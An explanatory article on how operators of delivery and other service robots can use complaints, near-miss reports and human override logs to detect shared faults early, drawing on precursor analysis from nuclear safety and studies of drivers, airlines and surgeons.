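# Using complaints, near misses and operator overrides as early warnings in service robot deployments

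## What are complaints, near misses and overrides, and when does harm become systemic?

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside factory production. They carry meals along sidewalks, clean the floors of shops and airports, or take medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The organisations that run them collect a lot of information about minor problems: complaints from people who met a robot, reports of near misses, and logs of overrides, when a person stopped or corrected the robot. Safety staff can use these records to look for a fault before it injures someone.

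The same event can look very different in each record. In an invented example, a delivery robot stops on the kerb ramp at a crossing to wait for a gap in the traffic. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing towards it and cannot get onto the sidewalk, so she waits in the road for a minute and a half while a car steers round her. She rings the number on the robot's side. A remote supervisor looks at the video and backs the robot up two metres, and the woman gets past.

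The complaint log now records which corner she was at, roughly what time it was, and how frightening it was to be stuck in the road. It does not record the software version or why the robot chose the ramp. The override log gives the exact time, the robot's number and position, and the command "reverse, 2 m" with the reason code "obstruction", but nothing to suggest that a wheelchair user was involved. A near-miss record exists only if somebody watches the video and writes one, such as "wheelchair user in carriageway, car passed within about a metre, no contact". But a reviewer who focuses on the car may well file the event under traffic and leave out the blocked ramp, which was the reason she was in the road.

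Suppose the cause was a waiting point that an employee had placed a metre too far forward on the operator's map. None of the three records would show this, so someone would have to compare them and then check the map. Serve Robotics, a US company that runs delivery robots, describes a similar review in *Accessibility*. When a person raises an issue, its team may examine internal logs, sensor or video data, and accounts from the people involved.

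### The terms

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a *service robot* in its robotics vocabulary as a robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". A machine needs some autonomy to count as a robot. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, uses the same vocabulary in its statistics, so its *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026) puts teleoperated manipulators in a separate class of "robotic devices". A sidewalk robot that drives itself and gets occasional remote help has enough autonomy to meet the definition.

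The *operator* is the organisation that runs the robots, such as Serve or its competitor Coco Robotics. A *supervisor* is a person who watches or steers them, like the one who backed the robot off the ramp. The terms are easily confused because companies and journalists often call a supervisor a "remote operator", and ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a standard on safety management for robot services, defines "operator" differently. In the standard, an operator is the person or agency that starts, monitors and stops the robot, while the organisation responsible for running it is the "operator agency". In its example of a robot that brings food to tables, the restaurant is the operator agency and the employee who enters the destination is the operator. A different organisation may have planned the service and hold overall responsibility for it, and another may have built the robot, so the records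 of a single event can end up in several firms. Under the standard, the service provider is expected to pass safety information from daily use back to the robot's supplier.

A *complaint* is any report of dissatisfaction or concern from a user, bystander, worker or resident, whether or not harm occurred. Examples include the wheelchair user's call and a cook's grumble that robots queue in front of the kitchen door.

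A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. An *incident* is an event that caused injury, damage or loss of access. Both happened during the minute and a half at the crossing. The car that steered round the woman was a near miss, and the blocked ramp was an incident because she lost access to the sidewalk.

Safety standards often draw this line elsewhere. ISO 45001, the international standard for health and safety at work, defines an incident as anything arising from work that "could or does result in injury and ill health", in the wording reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Incident*, so near misses count. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, follows the same usage and recommends collecting near misses as "a free lesson" in preventing accidents. Anyone comparing two operators' incident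 counts therefore has to check whether each includes near misses. The robot-service standard calls a near miss a "near-hit" and defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Under that definition, keeping a wheelchair user off the sidewalk does not count as harm. The wider definition, which includes loss of access, is better for machines that share sidewalks with disabled people.

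An *override* is any human action, on site or remote, that stops, replaces or corrects what the robot was doing. A nurse who presses the stop button overrides the robot, and so does a shopkeeper who drags it away from his door, though the shopkeeper's action may never be logged as an override. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, uses the word for the reverse case, describing emergency braking that will "override the command" of a supervisor who unintentionally steers a robot towards a collision. Such braking falls outside the definition because the robot is correcting a person, but it is still worth logging, since it may indicate a supervisor's mistake or a poor camera view.

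*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, measured in kilometres, hours, deliveries or road crossings. Ten complaints in a month mean little until they are divided by exposure. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported a daily average of 792 robots making deliveries, up from 160 a year earlier, and 9,809 hours a day in which robots were available, up from 1,723. The later figures include hospital robots from a company that Serve bought in January 2026. The number of robots grew about fivefold, but the hours grew 5.7-fold because the average robot was available for longer each day. If complaints had tripled over that year, complaints per available hour would have fallen by nearly half.

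The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. Serve had deployed a total of more than 2,000 robots by then, and dividing by 2,000 instead of 792 would give a rate less than half as high. For the blocked ramp, the natural unit is the crossing, since a robot can drive a long way through a park without reaching a crossing.

*Potential severity* is the worst harm an event could plausibly have caused, rather than the harm it did cause. In March 2026 two delivery robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, drove into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Judged by the outcome, these were cases of property damage. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, quotes a parent as saying that "if someone had been on the other side of that glass", the stories would have been very different.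 Potential severity also depends on speed. Serve's newest sidewalk robots can reach 18 km/h, at which a robot has about 13 times the kinetic energy it has at a walking pace of 5 km/h. The same kind of collision can therefore deserve a different rating depending on where it happens and how fast the robot is moving.

### How a fleet works

Serve's annual report describes the daily routine of a large fleet. The robots start from a depot near the area they serve. When an order comes in from a delivery platform, a robot drives to the restaurant, where staff load it, and then to the customer, who unlocks the lid with an app or a code. Onboard software does most of the driving. Its AI models identify sidewalk surfaces, crossings, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where moving objects will go.

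Supervisors watch the fleet by video over the mobile network and help at crossings or when a robot cannot find a way forward. Because the robots drive alone for stretches, one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. A supervisor can do little for a robot with an empty battery or serious damage, so a field worker goes out to repair it or bring it back. At night the robots return to the depot, where staff charge, maintain and, when necessary, upgrade them.

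Much of this is common to the whole fleet. Serve Robotics improves its AI models through frequent software updates and trains them partly on the unusual situations its robots meet each day. A problem one robot meets can therefore lead to better driving by all the others, but a mistake in an update can also spread across the fleet.

Shared maps can also spread one error to many robots. Coco's robots, about 1,000 of them in the United States and Europe, log the obstacles they encounter, and the company stores the data to alert other robots, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Coco was then about to send the same data to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. That is a sensible use of the data, but a wrong entry, such as a fallen scooter that someone has since picked up, could send several robots and some blind pedestrians on a detour.

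### When harm is systemic

Harm is *systemic* when it repeats because its cause is shared. The cause can sit in quite different parts of the service, as these invented cases show:

- Software: an update makes every robot slower to recognise glass.
- A map: an employee has placed the waiting points at several crossings on the kerb ramps.
- A procedure: the depot sends out all its robots at eight o'clock through one gate.
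- A training habit: instructors teach supervisors to park a waiting robot close to the kerb, where the ramps are.
- A business rule: the operator penalises late deliveries, so supervisors put off stopping a robot that is behind schedule.

When a bad procedure, habit or business rule causes harm, the operator could take the robot apart after every complaint without finding a fault.

A rough test for systemic harm is whether any other robot in the fleet, or any other supervisor on the shift, would have produced the same event in the same place. If so, the cause is probably shared. A worn wheel bearing is not a shared cause unless the whole batch of bearings is bad. The test does not depend on severity. A systemic harm can be minor each time and still seriously affect people who encounter it repeatedly. For example, a wheelchair user who lives in the district may meet the misplaced waiting point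 on every trip to the shops. Whether minor events like this also predict serious ones is disputed.

A mild real example occurred in Chicago on Monday, 31 August 2026, when a group of Coco's delivery robots crowded a sidewalk (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). A runner, Becca Ostien, filmed them and captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning". CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports that residents used the occasion to vent their frustration about blocked sidewalks.

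In ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco attributed the incident to a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. The company said that the robots were back to normal within minutes, and that it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards against a repeat.

None of these outlets mentions an injury. Strictly speaking, a sidewalk that people cannot use is a loss of access, so the cluster was an incident, though a very minor one. It is instructive because no single robot need have been defective. Delivery robots routinely change route, and few people would have noticed one doing so. The problem arose because several did it together. This is Coco's own account, and "deployment error" could mean a software bug or a wrong instruction from staff, but either way the robots shared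 a cause.

The cluster was also easy to notice because the robots were all in one place. The misplaced waiting points are harder to notice. They would delay one person at one corner and another at a different corner two weeks later, and each complaint would look like bad luck on its own.

### What growth does to a rare fault

How long a shared fault stays hidden, and how much harm it does in the meantime, depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Take an invented fleet of 100 delivery robots, each driving 20 km a day, so 2,000 km a day in all. Suppose a fault in their common software strikes once in 50,000 km on average. The expected number of events is

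robots × kilometres per robot per day × days ÷ 50,000.

For the 100 robots, that is about one event every 25 days. A fleet of 2,000 robots with the same software would cover 40,000 km a day, and the fault would appear about 0.8 times a day.

| Robots (invented fleet) | Kilometres a day | Average time between events | Expected events in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,500 days | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 25 days | 1.2 |
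| 500 | 10,000 | 5 days | 6 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 1.25 days | 24 |

The robots are equally good in every row. The figures are averages, and real events bunch together and leave gaps, so an operator needs statistical tests before reading much into a bad week. In the top row, a single robot would have to drive for nearly seven years before its operator could expect to see such a fault once, so a small trial is no protection against it.

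A large fleet has the advantage that its faults show up sooner. If the operator's staff need three events to recognise a pattern, they wait 75 days on average with 100 robots and less than four days with 2,000. Both fleets have had three events by then, but if the operator takes another month to find, test and install a fix, the small fleet has about 1.2 more events and the large fleet about 24. To limit the large fleet to 1.2, the operator would have to install the fix within a day and a half. Few engineers could find and test a proper fix that quickly, so a large operator also needs a stopgap, such as a lower speed or a closed route.

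The three-event assumption is also optimistic because it treats every event as reported. If only one affected person in ten complains and the operator has no other source of information, it takes about 30 events to produce three complaints. The fleet of 2,000 would reach 30 events in five or six weeks, but the fleet of 100 would need about two years, and by then the staff who took the first complaint may have left.

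The calculation assumes that the fault occurs at the same rate per kilometre as the fleet grows. That may not hold, since growth takes robots into new districts with different kerbs, crowds and weather. Even at a constant rate, staff can lose their sense of how often the fault normally occurs. Serve's daily active robots increased fivefold in one year, the same ratio as the step from 100 robots to 500 in the table. Staff used to one such event every 25 days would then see one every five days, even though the robots drove no worse than before.

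## Do minor events predict serious harm?

Most events in an operator's records hurt nobody. Safety staff study them anyway, on the assumption that they share causes with the few events that do serious harm. H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, popularized this assumption. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

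*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates the triangle into two ideas: less severe events outnumber more severe ones, and both have similar causes. Preventing serious harm by reducing minor events depends on the second idea. If robots queue in front of a kitchen door 300 times for every time one hits a pedestrian, the counts form a triangle, but the two events have different causes, so clearing the doorway will not prevent collisions.

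### The case against the triangle

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) looked for the original research but could not find it, and even the book's fifth edition was based only on the earlier editions. Heinrich also changed his description of the ratio without explaining why. In 1931 he wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second edition he replaced that statement with one that the accidents were "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. Manuele applies this last version to a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would implausibly give the worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

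Many people who quote the ratio also misread it. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner as "major", and only scratches, bruises and other first-aid cases as "minor". The single case at the top of the triangle is therefore usually much less serious than a death, and the ratio doesn't estimate how many near misses precede a death.

Insurance data give a more direct reason to doubt that minor events predict serious harm. American employers' injury claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but Manuele calculates that the percentage drop in claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the drop in claims below $2,000.

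Minor and serious events can move in opposite directions. Carrier Management (2026) published figures for 2025 from Lytx, a company that monitors vehicle fleets. Severe crashes per mile fell by 4% and moderately severe ones by 41%, while low-severity incidents rose by 16%. A manager who tracked only low-severity incidents would have concluded that driving was becoming more dangerous.

These figures are good evidence against using the total number of minor events as a safety score. They are weaker evidence that minor events are useless, because they combine every kind of accident. If a building firm halves the number of cut fingers but has as many falls from scaffolds as before, its small claims will drop without a drop in its large ones. This would happen even if near-falls from scaffolds predicted real falls very well.

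### Counting only events on the path to harm

The usual reply to the critics is to count only the minor events that share a causal path with serious ones, meaning that the same sequence would have caused serious harm if one or two more things had gone wrong. Manuele accepts a version of this, writing that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a lot of energy is present, as with powered mobile equipment.

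A delivery robot is powered mobile equipment, though fairly light and slow, but the dangerous energy need not come from the robot. In the invented case of the blocked kerb ramp, the robot was standing still, and the passing car endangered the woman in the wheelchair. A reviewer who traced what could have happened next would group the event with the road collisions, while one who looked only at the robot's speed would group it with the queues at the kitchen door.

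The weakness of this rule is that someone has to know the path to serious harm before counting the events on it. That is reasonable for collisions with pedestrians, which are easy to imagine, but harder for a new machine that may injure people in ways nobody has yet thought of.

### How precursor analysis works

Nuclear engineers have turned the rule into a calculation. Severe reactor accidents are far too rare to count, so in 1978 a review committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, to analyse lesser events for what they could have become. The NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted. A *precursor* is an event that takes a plant some of the way towards core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*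 (2024) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Plants report certain events to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of a safety system. They also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They discard about 85% of the reports.
2. An analyst makes a rough calculation for each remaining event, often on pessimistic assumptions, and drops the event if the risk is still negligible. The analyst also searches the plant's other reports, up to a year back, for equipment that was out of action at the same time.
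3. If the event survives, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and enters what actually failed. The rest of the equipment and the crew keep their usual chances of failing. The model then gives the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core.
4. A second analyst checks the work. The NRC treats a result of at least one in a million as a precursor in most cases, and a result of at least one in 1,000 as a significant precursor. The plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a precursor before the NRC finalises the analysis.

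If the event disturbed the reactor, for example by forcing it to shut down, the analyst calculates a *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that the disturbance happened. If equipment was only broken for a while, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose over that period. A backup generator that is out of order for three months gets a higher figure than one out of order for a day.

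Near misses vary greatly in how likely they were to cause serious harm. On 24 July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the probability of core damage from this event at four in a million. In March 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Analysts later put the chance of core damage at 40%. Neither event damaged a core, and a simple tally would count them equally, although core damage was about 100,000 times more likely in the fire.

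The NRC's list also includes an event that did foreshadow an accident. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that time the core melted. Analysts later rated the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, but the programme did not exist in 1977, so the rating came too late to help.

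Once each event has a probability, analysts can add them up. For several kinds of event, with count *n* and probability of harm *p* for each kind,

expected harm = (n₁ × p₁) + (n₂ × p₂) + (n₃ × p₃) + …

The NRC publishes a yearly index on this principle. Its staff identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. If the NRC had tracked only the number of precursors, preventing those two would have lowered its figure by less than 3%.

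### A worked example for delivery robots

The invented fleet of 100 delivery robots drives 60,000 km in 30 days. Suppose that in one month its staff record 200 close passes, in which a robot leaves a pedestrian too little room. They also record five cases in which the software fails to detect a glass panel ahead and the robot avoids it only because a supervisor steps in or the route happens to turn.

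Nobody was hurt in any of these events, so the staff have to estimate how often each kind would end in injury. For the glass panels, they can follow the NRC's approach of taking the failure as given and asking what else would have had to go wrong. Say there is a 1 in 2 chance that neither the supervisor nor the route keeps the robot from hitting the glass, a 2 in 5 chance that the glass then breaks, and a 1 in 4 chance that the broken glass injures someone. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20 chance of injury. For a close pass, the staff estimate 1 in 1,000.

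| Event (invented fleet, 30 days) | Count | Chance of injury per event | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Undetected glass panel | 5 | 1 in 20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 205 | | 0.45 |

The total is the average number of injuries the staff would see if they could repeat the month many times. The chance of at least one injury in the month is about 37%.

The five glass panels contribute slightly more expected harm than the 200 close passes, which affects what the operator should fix first. Halving the close passes would cut recorded events by 49% but expected injuries by only 22%. Fixing the glass problem would cut expected injuries by 56%, even though recorded events would fall by only about 2%, too little to notice on a monthly chart.

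The ranking depends on uncertain estimates, though. The glass panels rank as the worse problem only if their true probability is above 1 in 25, and no operator could tell 1 in 20 from 1 in 25 after a handful of events. The staff can reasonably conclude that the two problems are similarly important, but not that glass is worse.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer if the steps have a common cause. For example, low sun on a glass panel may confuse the robot's software and dazzle the supervisor watching through the robot's camera. The supervisor is then least likely to help when the software fails, so 1 in 2 is too optimistic. The NRC's analysts look for overlapping failures for a similar reason.

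An operator also has to choose which harm to calculate the risk of. The NRC uses a single outcome, core damage, but a robot can bruise an ankle or push a wheelchair user into traffic, and the sum above treats every injury alike. The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate sum for serious injuries. Loss of access does not need a forecast, because the harm has already happened.

### Tests on drivers

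The calculation assumes that near misses and accidents share causes, which road researchers have tested more thoroughly than most. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers used cameras and sensors to record everyday driving in ordinary cars. They counted a "near-crash" when someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, even at very low speed. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared 68 crashes with 760 near-crashes from the study.

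Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a statistical model of the data, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.14 to 1.33). The model estimates about 0.1 crashes during the study for a driver with no near-crashes, about 0.28 for a driver with five, and about 0.8 for a driver with ten. Because the crashes and near-crashes come from the same study period, the result shows a correlation but does not test whether near-crashes predict later crashes.

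Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together across settings. Ideally, the ratio of near-crashes to crashes stays constant. If there were ten near-crashes for every crash on dry roads but only five on wet ones, counting near-crashes alone would underestimate the relative danger of wet roads by half. In the 100-Car data, the ratio changed with traffic density, road surface condition and road layout, but did not differ significantly by weather, lighting, or the driver's age or sex.

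When the researchers added near-crashes to the crash data, they underestimated every risk factor they assessed, compared with using crashes alone, but their estimates became more precise. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for finding serious risk factors in small studies, and that the true risk is probably at least as high as the estimate.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) reached a much less reassuring result with the same data in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*. They used extreme value statistics, which estimates very rare events from the most extreme of the common ones. They found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes and near-crashes in which a driver hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead. They concluded that the crashes of this type in the study had little relevance for improving road safety.

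Guo and colleagues' figures suggest one reason for the mismatch. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes, but in nine of the 14 crashes the driver did not brake or swerve at all. Near-crash data therefore consist mainly of successful reactions, while many crashes happen because nobody reacted. Guo and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, because they treat a driver's reaction as part of the outcome and not as a risk factor. It is a problem for robot operators who search the logs for hard braking. A robot that does not detect a glass panel will not brake for it, so the search will miss that close call.

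*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger study of human drivers, then compared them with crashes of different severity and with normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes are a valid substitute for crashes when studying moderate- and high-severity events, but called for more work on the most extreme crashes, which an operator would most like to predict.

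### Tests on airlines and surgeons

A near miss that shares a cause with an accident can help prevent an accident only if the organisation responds to it. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after different kinds of event, accounting for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

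Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a near miss as obvious if it fell into a category that airlines already recognised and that was known to have caused accidents. The article also describes the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 in Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway, a technique that had seemed to work before. This time the aircraft broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

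Counting only known causal paths can leave other dangers unaddressed. If an operator's list of recognised dangers contains "close pass" but not "undetected glass", staff may improve the passing distance and ignore the glass panels. The NRC's screeners can keep an event that fits none of the listed categories, which gives them some protection against this problem. An operator could easily copy that rule.

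The university's article also shows that near misses are hard to interpret even with good measurements. Researchers monitored aircraft on the ground at four airports for a month and counted the times two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, but no aircraft collided.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
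| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. (The article says near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by its own counts Atlanta's rate was slightly lower.) Madsen and colleagues ask whether a busy airport with many close encounters is heading for a collision or is simply good at handling aircraft at close quarters. The counts cannot answer this because they give only the number of near collisions (*n* in precursor analysis), not the probability that one becomes a collision (*p*).

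In a 2017 study in *JAMA Surgery*, Cooper and colleagues tested whether patient complaints about surgeons predict surgical complications, using data on 32,125 patients at seven academic medical centres. They included only surgeons with at least two years of complaint records before the operation, so the complaints preceded the outcomes. *Patient complaints identify surgeons with higher rates of postop complications* (Mathias, 2017) reports that 3,501 of the patients, or 11%, had a complication. After statistical adjustment, the complication rate was 13.9% higher for patients of surgeons in the quarter with the most complaints than for patients of surgeons in the quarter with the fewest.

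That is a relative difference. If 10 in 100 patients of the least criticised surgeons had complications, about 11.4 in 100 patients of the most criticised surgeons would. This difference is well worth knowing about across a hospital system, but detecting it between two individual surgeons would take thousands of operations.

The complaints were about rude and disrespectful behaviour, which does not itself cause infections. A plausible explanation for the link is that surgeons who are dismissive of patients also communicate badly with the surgical team. If so, the complaints and complications share a cause, though neither causes the other. This complicates the advice to count only events on a path to serious harm. Robots queueing at the kitchen door do not directly cause collisions, but a site with many complaints about queueing may be badly planned or short of staff, which could also make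 collisions more likely. It makes sense to leave such complaints out of the expected-harm sum but still compare their rate between sites.

### What transfers to service robots

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on service robots. The method of multiplying counts by probabilities should still apply, because it works for any machine whose possible accidents someone can describe. But there is no reason to expect robots to match figures from other fields, such as 300 harmless events for each major injury or a 23% rise in collisions with every near miss.

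The comparison between drivers applies particularly poorly to robots. Guo and colleagues could link near-crashes to crashes partly because some people drive worse than others. A hundred robots with the same software are more like one driver than a hundred different ones, so ranking them by near misses would mostly show which robots had difficult routes. An operator would learn more by comparing near misses across crossings, software versions or supervisors' shifts.

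A software update can also change the ratio between near misses and harm overnight, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly. If an update makes robots brake earlier and harder for pedestrians, the log may show more emergency stops even though the danger has fallen. An update that makes them worse at recognising glass could lead to fewer stops and more collisions. After each major update, staff should treat their old probabilities as out of date until they have checked them.

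An operator could use its own records to rank crossings by near-miss rate over six months, then check whether the worst ones have more incidents in the next six. This is difficult because injuries are rare. At 0.45 expected injuries a month, the invented fleet of 100 robots would need more than 12 years to record 68, the number of crashes in the 100-Car analysis. A fleet of 2,000 with the same rates would need less than eight months. A small operator could get an answer sooner by predicting any physical contact with a person or object, as the road researchers did, but a test based on light bumps would not show whether near misses predict serious injuries.

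## What can complaints reveal that the robot does not record?

A delivery robot logs its own movements in detail, but it logs people only as far as its sensors detect them. Josh Robertson, who later started a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, met one while walking with his family, and "we instinctively got out of its way", he says in CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The robot's log for that minute probably shows a clear path and no braking. It would look much the same if somebody had stepped off the kerb into traffic to avoid the robot. A reviewer could see the difference on video, but would have little reason to watch hours of uneventful footage without a complaint.

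Contact is easier to log, but a robot may not register a light touch, such as a knock against its thin flag, and its cameras cannot show how badly someone is hurt. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he stumbled over a robot as he came round a corner, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches. GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports what may be the same accident, in which a man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said that the person "simply walked away" with "no visible marks", though the company later processed a claim for him.

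Sometimes a complaint contains the cause of a failure. *Using Online Customer Reviews* (Honig, Bartal and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that mistook dark carpets for the top of a staircase. Some owners taped over the sensors so that it would clean the carpet, and taped robots then ran into obstacles and fell down real stairs. Only the owners knew about the tape, since the robot's own data would presumably show a sensor that detected solid floor everywhere.

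### Taking a complaint

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* describes how an Uber Eats delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner one evening in spring 2026. The robot, made by Avride, weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg). She had only a scratch, but she worried about children and people with limited mobility, so she tried to report it.

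The complainant made about ten calls, which took half a day. Uber's support representative did not seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. An Avride representative offered to file a report with the insurer, although the complainant did not want to make a claim. The state's Bureau of Consumer Protection sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. A dispatcher at 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests, suggested filing a police report to get the video.

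It would have been simpler to use the QR code or phone number on Avride's robots, or the email address Pennsylvania's transport department has for such reports. Avride notified the department, as state rules require, and the department says this was the first such bump officially reported in the state. An operator could prevent most of this trouble by training the delivery platform's support staff to recognise a robot complaint and pass it on. It should also let people report a danger without opening an insurance claim.

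Gordon-Washington said the robot "kept coming at me, like once or twice more". Avride said the robot was completing a turn it had already begun when it made "minor contact". Both accounts may be true, since a robot that keeps turning after it touches someone could easily feel as if it were pushing again. An engineer who has both accounts can ask why the robot did not stop turning when it made contact.

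The questions on the complaint form also affect how useful the complaints are. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects in American cars, asked people to choose the affected parts from 18 options that it did not define. The employee who read the complaints first estimated that 50 to 75% named the wrong part, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General. About a quarter had too little detail to tell whether there was a safety problem.

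A passer-by is even less likely to know whether a robot has a bad map or a bad camera. The form should ask what happened, where and when, which way the robot was heading, and what the person had to do to get past. It should also ask for the robot's name, if it has one. Serve's robots have names such as Valerie and Cassius, which are easier to remember than a serial number.

### Matching, merging and coding

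Staff can find the right log almost immediately if the caller gives the robot's name, but otherwise they have to search by place and time. Suppose that 12 of the invented fleet's 100 robots pass a certain corner at random times during a ten-hour day. If the time the caller gives is accurate to within 15 minutes, the chance that at least one other robot passed in that half hour is about 45%. The chance falls to 18% if the time is accurate to within five minutes. Robots bunch together at mealtimes, so the risk of blaming the wrong one is often higher.

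Recorded times can be unreliable. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) linked two sets of official records on fatal crashes in Arkansas, both drawn from the same police reports. The times differed by one to five minutes in 32% of the matched pairs, and the study did not match records whose times were further apart.

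Recorded locations can also mislead. The City of Chicago's *311 Service Requests* notes that calls for information often carry the address of the 311 centre itself, so mapping them as complaints would show a false cluster of problems there.

Staff then have to merge reports of the same event. Gordon-Washington's single bump could have ended up in the files of Uber, Avride, three public agencies and two politicians' offices. Staff should still keep every account, since a second witness may have noticed a car that the first missed. If one person reports blockages on ten different mornings, staff should count ten events, even though the reports come from the same caller.

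Next, staff code the complaint, which means giving it standard labels so that they can count and compare. In the invented case of the woman whose way onto the sidewalk was blocked by a waiting robot, the coded record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot blocks kerb ramp | Caller |
| Place | Crossing, north-east ramp | Caller, checked against robot's position |
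| Person affected | Wheelchair user | Caller |
| Actual harm | Loss of access for 90 seconds | Caller and video |
| Potential severity | Death or serious injury from a passing car | Reviewer's judgement |
| Robot, time, software version | Robot 47, 17:42, version 8.1 | Log |

If the form had a single field for "type of complaint", a clerk would have to choose between obstruction and traffic and leave the other unrecorded. The separate field for the person affected lets staff find every event involving a wheelchair user, whatever the hazard.

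The last step is to reply. Residents and ward staff described Chicago's 311 system as a "black hole", according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Lack of Clarity, Transparency in the 311 Request Process* (2026). The 40th Ward's *Constituent Service Requests* warns residents that a request may appear as completed when the problem hasn't been solved. A useful reply tells the person what staff found and what they changed, or why they changed nothing. Staff can also use the reply to ask about anything missing from the first report.

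### How reliable is the coding?

Two careful people will not always choose the same code. Researchers often measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. If two clerks each label a random 5% of complaints "injury", they will agree on 90.5% of all complaints, mostly because both leave the label off, but their kappa will be zero.

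*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) reports how consistently three reviewers coded 232 aviation safety narratives. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 for whether a narrative mentioned a technical factor, 0.77 for a human factor and 0.69 for a consequence. For "contributing factors", all three reviewers agreed on 95% of narratives, but kappa was only 0.06 because they always agreed that there were none.

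Language models can classify complaints much faster than people, but they tend to do better on broad questions than detailed ones. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, OpenAI's o4-mini classified 200 Swedish incident reports by whether medication was involved and agreed with pharmacists on 192 (96%). Its accuracy was 76.5% when it had to choose a subcategory.

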